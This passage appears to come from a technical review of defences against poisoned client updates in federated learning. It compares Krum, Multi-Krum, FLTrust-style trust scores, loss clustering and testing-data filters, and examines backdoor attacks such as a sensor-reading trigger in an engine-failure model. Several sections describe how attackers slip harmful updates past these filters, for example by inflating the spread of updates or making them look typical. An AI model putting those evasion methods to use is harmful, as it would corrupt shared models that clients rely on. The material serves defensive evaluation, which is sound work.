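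Someone other than the server can hold the dataset. In a scheme called FL-Auditor, a third party keeps it and reviews the updates. *FL-OA* (2026) builds on this idea but notes that in practice the auditor's data still differs from the data on clients' devices. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a trusted client could temporarily act as the server and use its own records. The method groups clients by their loss on the trusted data and needs only one honest client besides the server. It did better than Krum and Multi-Krum in the paper's tests. The trusted client's records never leave it, but they may be a poor sample of all clients' data.

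### Comparing updates without seeing them

FLTrust's comparison is simple enough to run on secret shares. Mai, Yan and Pang, in *RFLPA*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, combine it with secure aggregation:

1. The server trains on its own dataset, for which they suggest about 200 examples, and sends the resulting update to the clients.
2. Each client rescales its own update to the same length, rounds it, and sends encrypted secret shares of it to the other clients through the server.
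3. The clients use these shares to compute shares of two numbers for each update: its squared length, and its dot product with the server's update.
4. The server recovers both numbers, checks that no update is too long, and calculates the trust scores.
5. The clients combine their shares according to the trust scores, and the server reconstructs the weighted average.

To reduce traffic, RFLPA has each share cover several parameters at once. Without an extra step, the server would learn the separate product for each parameter and could divide by its own values to recover a client's update. For example, if the server's update is (2, 1) and the client's is (3, 5), the products are 6 and 5, and dividing them by 2 and 1 gives (3, 5). To prevent this, the clients add up the products while they are still secret, so the server learns only the total, 11.

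The server therefore learns each client's trust score and the final average, and not any individual update. But every client receives the server's update, which an attacker can use to design a harmful update with a high trust score. The server's update could also reveal something about the examples it was computed from, which would matter if former clients had donated them but not if they were public.

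RFLPA needs much less computation than SLVR, which runs each client's whole model on secret shares. For a model with 1.6 million parameters, each RFLPA client's traffic is about 82.5 MB per round, regardless of the number of clients. Mai and colleagues report that this is at least 75% less than with BREA, which compares the clients' updates with one another and needs no testing data.

The accuracy gain over BREA was small. The table gives results on CIFAR-10.

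| Method | No attackers | 30% send random noise | 30% flip labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76% | 13% | 59% |
| BREA | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| RFLPA | 74% | 69% | 69% |

When attackers used random noise, the server's dataset raised accuracy by only one percentage point. It helped more when attackers flipped labels or when there were no attackers. Mai and colleagues say that an operator who can't find a suitable dataset could replace the trust scores with Krum in the same framework.

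### When the testing data gets old

A dataset that matches the clients' data at first may not match it later. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift*, Peng, Zhang and Tang (2025) study data that changes periodically, gradually or at random, and find that the pattern of change significantly affects the model's performance.

In the example with models A and B, suppose rare cases made up 5% of all cases when the server collected its data. A was then the better model, and tests on the dataset correctly ranked it first. If rare cases become more common by one percentage point a month, B is better by the third month, but tests on the old dataset still rank A first. Drawing new test examples each round, as Zeno does, doesn't help if they come from that same dataset.

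Choi and colleagues give the example of hospitals in another region joining a federation with patients unlike the existing ones. When some clients in their experiment switched from MNIST digits to house numbers, two checks based on old MNIST data rejected every update from those clients, because the updates were far longer than the limit derived from the old data. A limit based on the median length of the clients' current updates, which used no stored data, had the same problem because most clients still had MNIST digits. So up-to-date testing data won't help if the server also rejects updates for being unusually long.

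Labelling another 100 examples every month would take little work for many tasks. It is harder to notice what has changed, because the server has no access to the clients' data. For instance, Google couldn't tell from its employees' typing that Gboard had become popular with a new group of users.

### Synthetic testing data

A server with too few real examples can generate synthetic ones. *GuardFed* (2025) does this for tables of personal data, where it checks clients' models for fairness as well as accuracy. It fits a Gaussian copula, a statistical model of how the values in each column are distributed and how the columns vary together, to a small number of real rows. It then generates new rows from the model and reuses them throughout training.

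Synthetic rows add less information than their number suggests. If the server generates 10,000 rows from 100 real ones, it can measure a model's accuracy to within 0.3 points on the synthetic data, but probably only to within about 3 points on real cases, because the synthetic data reproduces the sampling error of the original 100 rows. For example, if nobody in the original rows is over 70, they contain no evidence about how older people's incomes depend on their other attributes.

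Suitable public data is also scarce in federated distillation, where clients exchange their models' predictions on a shared set of examples instead of their weights. Here the data helps train models rather than detect bad ones. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews 51 studies and warns that a general-purpose public dataset gives worse results when it differs from the clients' data. Of the methods that address this problem, 71% generate synthetic data or reconstruct examples from a trained model.

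Clients can also build a synthetic dataset together. In *Secure Federated Data Distillation* (2025), each client adjusts a shared set of artificial examples so that a model trained on it performs about as well as one trained on real data. The server combines the adjusted versions and repeats the process, without receiving any original records. Such a dataset could reflect groups that no public collection covers. But if the server used it for testing, malicious clients would have helped create the data used to check their updates. The scores may also be inaccurate, because a small distilled set made for training doesn't have to contain common and rare cases in their real proportions.

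## Can distances or test scores tell a harmful update from an unusual one?

Filters can reject honest clients with unusual data, and they can accept harmful updates that stay close to the honest ones or do well on ordinary test examples. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that no choice of distance or test score prevents both errors, and that a filter that reliably stops attackers also stops clients from learning from one another.

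In their description, a filter gives each update θ a score R(θ) and accepts the update if the score is below a threshold δ. The score takes one of two forms:

- **Distance-based:** R(θ) = Δ(θ, θ*), the distance from θ to a reference update θ*.
- **Behaviour-based:** R(θ) = π(θ; D) − π(θ*; D), where π measures how a model behaves on data D, for example its loss.

Multi-Krum is classed as distance-based, although Krum compares each update with its nearest neighbours rather than with a single reference point. SecProbe's accuracy scores are behaviour-based.

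### Does a safe distance leave anything to learn?

The argument compares two games. In the robustness game, a participant receives an update and must decide whether it is benign or malicious, using its own data and any other information it has, such as the other clients' updates. In the learning game, the participant must use only its own data to produce a model whose loss is within ε of the best possible. A participant has a high "learning potential" if it would do much better in the learning game with everyone's data.

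Raynal and Troncoso conclude that a participant who always wins the robustness game with a distance-based score can also win the learning game, for every ε. Their proof sketch argues that the participant must know which updates would improve the model in order to set a boundary with every benign update inside and every malicious one outside. The participant could then build the model itself by searching inside the boundary for good updates, even if the search took impractically long, so it would gain nothing from the other clients.

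The sketch leaves out that a server can get information from its clients. In the seven-client example, Krum's server has no data, but it can infer from the clients' updates that good ones lie near 1.1, because most of the clients are honest. It needs those updates to do this, so it couldn't have built the model alone. A participant can use the other clients' updates in the robustness game but not in the learning game, so winning one doesn't necessarily mean winning the other.

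The theorem also covers only perfect detection, whereas Krum promises only to limit the error.

Raynal and Troncoso argue that a limit on distance only delays an attack, because an attacker who can move the model by δ in each round can move it by δτ in τ rounds. Their argument leaves out the honest clients' corrections. Suppose a model has one parameter, honest updates close a tenth of the gap to its best value each round, and an attacker adds 0.05 each round. The attacker would move the parameter by 5 in 100 rounds without corrections, but with them it can't push the parameter more than 0.5 from its best value, because at that distance the honest correction is also 0.05.

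Their experiments support the argument best for rules with a fixed limit. In one such rule, each client clips the updates it receives to within a distance δ of its own. At δ = 0.5, neither honest clients nor attackers made much progress in 50 epochs. At δ = 5, honest clients learned quickly, but attackers could take almost complete control of the model. Setting δ from the spread of the updates didn't help, because attackers nearly tripled δ by sending updates that increased the spread. Krum is less exposed to this trick because its scores ignore the most distant updates.

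They also attacked Multi-Krum directly. The malicious clients used the takeover formula for plain averaging, with a model whose weights are all zero as the target:

- **Handwritten digits (MNIST), two of 20 clients malicious.** On non-IID data, the model learned nothing and its weights approached zero. On IID data it learned, but still moved slowly towards the target.
- **Diabetes prediction, two of ten clients malicious, IID data.** The final model predicted "no diabetes" for everyone. Its error rate was only 32%, because most people in the test data did not have diabetes.
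- **Steering a car, one of 11 clients malicious, data divided evenly.** The final model always predicted a steering angle of 0°.

It is unclear how these attacks got past Multi-Krum. In the MNIST test, an update that cancels 18 honest ones would be about four times as long as a typical honest update if the honest updates were unrelated, and 18 times as long if they were identical. Multi-Krum accepted only about 11 of the 20 updates, so it should have rejected such an outlier. Raynal and Troncoso don't report which updates it accepted.

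The diabetes result also needs to be compared with a training run without attackers, since 32% was the best error rate in the study whose setup they copied. The steering result is more convincing because an all-zero model does output 0°, but they trained for only a tenth as long as the original study did.

### Judging a model takes less data than training one

Raynal and Troncoso claim that, for behaviour-based scores, a participant's ability to judge updates is proportional to its ability to learn alone. They call a dataset "ε-representative" if, for every possible model of the chosen type, the average loss on the dataset is within ε of the true loss. A server with such a dataset can score any update accurately, but it can also train a model on the dataset alone and get within 2ε of the best possible loss. If the dataset leaves out part of the clients' data, the server can learn from the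 clients, but it can't judge their updates on the missing part.

The server can get its testing data from clients, "at the cost of privacy", or from a public source. In either case, they argue, if the data is good enough to judge updates, the server might as well train the model itself.

The weak point in this argument is "every possible model", because a server that receives 30 models only has to score those 30. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,740 random test examples are enough to measure the accuracy of all 30 to within five percentage points with 99% probability, whatever the size of the models. If the server then picks the model with the best score, that model's true accuracy is at most ten points below that of the best honest model, even if 29 of the 30 clients are malicious. The test examples must come from the right distribution, and the clients must not have seen or adapted to them,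 so the server would need fresh ones each round.

FLTrust's results suggest the same, since its 100 examples were enough to judge updates but far too few to train a good model. The argument from missing data still holds, though, because a larger dataset doesn't correct a mismatch.

Kritharakis and colleagues' proof for their loss-based method shows how much depends on this distinction. They consider a server that keeps only the model with the lowest test loss. If every model's test loss is within 0.02 of its true loss, and the honest models have an average true loss of 0.30, their average test loss is at most 0.32. The selected model's test loss can't be higher than that, so its true loss is at most 0.34. But they assume that test loss is this accurate for every possible model, which means the server could have trained alone to within 0.04 of the best possible loss. Their guarantee therefore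 doesn't answer Raynal and Troncoso unless it is restricted to the models that clients send.

Raynal and Troncoso tested their claim with ten MNIST clients, one of which judged the others' updates. They gave this client more and more data, adding either one digit at a time or random images of all digits. Its judgments improved as its learning potential fell. When digits were added one at a time, its accuracy rose substantially once it had eight of the ten. With a random 10% of the data, it wrongly accepted 32% of harmful updates under one scoring rule and 37% under another.

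Those error rates are weak evidence about attacks, because every client in the experiment was honest. Raynal and Troncoso called an update malicious if it failed the scoring rule on all of MNIST. If an honest update raised the loss by 0.001 but appeared to lower it by 0.001, accepting it counted as a security failure. A serious attack on overall accuracy would usually have a much larger effect. Raynal and Troncoso expect attackers who design updates to evade the test to get harmful updates accepted more often than the honest clients did, but they did not run that experiment.

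### Why a good test score can hide a backdoor

A backdoored model can get a high score because ordinary test examples don't contain the trigger. If an honest model and a backdoored one both classify 9,500 of 10,000 clean images correctly, SecProbe gives them the same score and the same chance of selection. A larger testing dataset doesn't help if it contains no triggers.

*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) measures accuracy on clean inputs separately from backdoor accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model gives the attacker's label. It also distinguishes artificial triggers from natural ones, such as a car's green color. A random testing dataset can contain natural triggers, but usually too few for a backdoor to noticeably lower accuracy. If one image in 1,000 shows a green car, 10,000 test images include about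 ten. Misclassifying all ten lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, less than the sampling error.

The August 2026 study *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* shows that this failure can be complete. Four clients trained a model to predict how many flight cycles an engine has left and whether it is about to fail. The data came from a NASA engine simulation and was non-IID because two clients had engines with one type of fault and the other two had engines with two types.

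One of the clients with two fault types was malicious. In 30% of its examples, it changed the last reading of a temperature sensor to an unusually low value and labelled the engine healthy. With plain averaging, the model classified 94.9% of failing engines as healthy when this low reading was present. On clean data, its average error was 16.9 cycles, compared with 16.6 without an attack.

The study recommends testing models on triggered examples as well as clean ones. This works if the server can guess the trigger, which is difficult when the attacker can choose it freely. Lachnit and Karame describe some attacks that adjust the trigger during training.

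### When distance stops a backdoor

Krum can reject a backdoored update without information about the trigger if the update is far enough from the honest ones. The aircraft-engine study measured how often the backdoor worked in three settings, each with one malicious client and five runs. The harder data covers six operating conditions instead of one.

| Setting | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Krum |
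|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clients | 94.9% | 49.8% | 6.4% |
| 6 clients | 45.8% | 18.2% | 3.4% |
| 4 clients, harder data | 99.9% | 92.6% | 16.1% |

Krum helped in all three settings, but its results varied. In the first setting, the standard deviation across runs was 10 percentage points, larger than the average success rate. Without any attack, Krum also raised the prediction error from 16.6 to 18.7 cycles.

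The variation was more serious when the attacker tried to ruin the model instead of planting a backdoor. Krum's error was about 19 cycles in four runs and 41 in the fifth, where it rejected the attacker but selected an honest client whose model predicted poorly.

The way the study divided the data may explain some of Krum's success against the backdoor. With four clients and *f* = 1, Krum compares each update only with its nearest neighbour, so it returns one of the two closest updates. The two clients with a single fault type had similar data and were both honest. If their updates were the closest pair, Krum would reject the attacker without detecting anything suspicious about its update. In the six-client test, the attacker was again in the group with two fault types. Moving it to the other group would show how much the division of data matters.

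Distance works best against attackers who multiply their updates to overcome averaging, because the multiplied updates are obvious outliers. But Krum doesn't average the update it selects with the others, so an attacker doesn't need to multiply its update, only make it look typical enough to be selected. The aircraft-engine study cites an attack that poisons only a few layers of the network, and reports that it got past Multi-Krum with a success rate of up to 97%. The study's own attacker used a fixed trigger and didn't try to evade Krum.

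The argument that small changes add up is also stronger for backdoors, because honest clients' data contains no artificial triggers and so doesn't directly correct the model's response to them. Further honest training still tends to weaken a backdoor, because the model gradually loses behaviour that training no longer reinforces. Lachnit and Karame measure this by counting the rounds from the end of an attack until backdoor accuracy falls below 50%.

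Sharing less of the model can make an unusual client look less like an attacker. In the aircraft-engine study, each client kept its own output layers and shared only the layers that process the sensor readings. Without Krum, this did not reliably protect honest clients, and the backdoor's success rate against them ranged from 14% to 100% between runs. When the server applied Krum to the shared layers, the average success rate fell to 2.8%, but the prediction error under attack rose from 15.8 to 17.6 cycles.

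### Loss-based clustering against Krum

Kritharakis and colleagues also compared their loss-based filter with Krum. The server splits the clients' models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, based on their losses on its trusted dataset, and averages the models in the low-loss group, so the filter doesn't need the number of attackers as an input.

The experiments used ten clients with IID data. Five of the clients became malicious in round 15 of 50. The table shows average accuracy from that round on.

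| Dataset and attack | Loss clustering | Krum | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 67.0% | 60.3% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | 64.9% | 60.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 64.9% | 59.0% | 65.4% |
| MNIST, flipped labels | 98.4% | 48.7% | 49.8% |
| MNIST, reversed signs | 98.4% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, flipped labels | 88.7% | 43.2% | 43.1% |

Loss clustering beat Krum in every test, but it beat Multi-Krum by a wide margin only when attackers flipped labels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Multi-Krum did about as well in the other tests. Multi-Krum beat Krum on CIFAR-10, probably because it averages several updates instead of using one.

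The label-flipping results are what one would expect if distances can't identify the honest group. Krum's guarantee allows at most three attackers among ten clients, but this test had five. With *f* = 5, each score counts three neighbours, and each attacker had four others that could fill those places. The attack changed every label, so a model that followed it would get almost every image wrong. A server that followed each group half the time would average about 49% on MNIST, close to what Krum and Multi-Krum achieved.

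Krum's success against reversed signs is harder to explain. Reversing the sign of every number in two updates leaves the distance between them unchanged, so five reversed updates should be about as close together as five honest ones. Krum may have kept selecting an honest client because that client's data happened to produce the update with the closest neighbours. The 97.5% result is therefore not good evidence that Krum can handle five attackers among ten clients.

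The test conditions also favoured the loss-based filter. The server's trusted examples came from each dataset's official test set and matched the clients' data. This left about 4,000 examples for scoring on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10. Kritharakis and colleagues did not test non-IID data or backdoors. The filter always splits the clients' losses into two groups, so if four honest clients had losses of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.60, it would drop the last one even if its data were merely unusual.

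### Using testing data before Krum

A server that has testing data can use it to remove suspicious updates before it runs Krum. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proposed such a filter after designing an attack that defeats Krum. For each client, the server:

1. runs Krum on all the updates and measures the resulting model's error on the testing dataset;
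2. runs Krum again without that client's update and measures the error again;
3. subtracts the second error from the first to get the client's "error rate impact".

The server removes the *f* clients with the largest impact on the error rate and runs Krum on the rest. A second version uses the loss instead of the error rate, and a third removes every client that either of the first two would remove.

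The filters were tested on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 test examples. The attackers knew the server used Krum but could not see the honest updates. The table gives the final model's error rate.

| Method | No attack | Attack designed for Krum |
|---|---|---|
| Krum alone | 14% | 72% |
| Error filter, then Krum | 14% | 62% |
| Loss filter, then Krum | 14% | 58% |
| Both filters, then Krum | 14% | 48% |

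Under attack, the combined filter lowered the model's error rate by 24 percentage points, but the model still got almost half the digits wrong. The filter did not raise the error rate when there was no attack.

One likely reason is that removing a single update rarely changes Krum's output. If Krum didn't select a client's update, removing that client usually has no measured impact. Several attackers can also send nearly identical updates, which improves their Krum scores. If the selected one is removed, Krum can select another in its place, so the error barely changes and the filter flags neither attacker. Scoring each client's model separately, as SecProbe does, would avoid this problem, but Fang and colleagues did not test that combination.

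The loss filter worked much better with the trimmed mean, where each update has some influence on the result. Under an attack designed for the trimmed mean, the filter reduced the error from 23% to 12%, the same error as without an attack. But under the attack designed for Krum, the filter raised the trimmed mean's error from 15% to 18%, probably because it removed honest clients. Switching from Krum to the trimmed mean would therefore have helped far more against that attack than adding a filter to Krum.

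A server could instead use testing data to choose between aggregation rules. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the server applies several rules in each round and keeps the result with the lowest loss on 100 held-out examples. In tests with 30 clients and non-IID data, no single rule was best against every attack. The combined method lost less than ten percentage points of accuracy on average on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, a round took 1.33 seconds of computation, compared with 0.30 seconds for Krum.

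Raynal and Troncoso doubt that combining distances with test scores can avoid the trade-off they describe, though they didn't test any combination. The results of Yue and colleagues suggest that combinations can still be useful, because different rules fail against different attacks. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, a combination that used no testing data did better than one that did, perhaps because the server had reused the same 100 examples too often. Yue and colleagues also designed an attack that did 5% to 15% more damage than earlier ones. And a server that chooses the rule with the lowest loss on clean examples won't necessarily choose one that removes a backdoor.

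### How far to trust the evaluations

*Decoding FL Defenses*, the review of 50 defence papers, identifies easy datasets as another reason to doubt many reported successes, besides weak attacks and IID data. About 30% of the papers used MNIST, on which even a weak defence can look strong. In the review's tests of the trimmed mean with 20% of clients malicious, attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST but by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. Another defence, FLDetector, found every attacker on MNIST and none on FEMNIST, where clients' handwriting differs.

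The review did not retest Krum or SecProbe, and none of the three defences it retested uses testing data on the server. But the comparisons above have the same weaknesses. Loss clustering was tested against simple attacks on IID data. Fang and colleagues used a strong attack designed for Krum, but tested their filters only on MNIST with a simple linear classifier. The aircraft-engine study used more realistic differences between clients, but it had very few clients and chose the best of 50 training rounds using the final test set, which a real server couldn't do.

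Only 4% of the papers in the review reported results for individual clients. Without such results, a filter that rejects unusual honest clients can look harmless. If five of 100 clients have unusual data and the model's accuracy for them falls from 90% to 50%, average accuracy falls by just two points. A reader could easily take that for the loss of accuracy that security measures normally cause.

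Evaluations can also make attacks look too strong. Lachnit and Karame examined 15 papers on backdoors and found no common standard for honest clients' training settings. In the published code for one strong attack, A3FL, honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began, which made it harder for them to undo the backdoor. Keeping the learning rate constant reduced backdoor accuracy after the attack by about 42%, but also reduced ordinary accuracy by up to 9.7%. Carefully chosen settings, without any filter, reduced the time A3FL's backdoor lasted by 98.6% and ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A fair test of Krum or SecProbe against backdoors would therefore tune the honest clients' training first, then measure what the filter adds.
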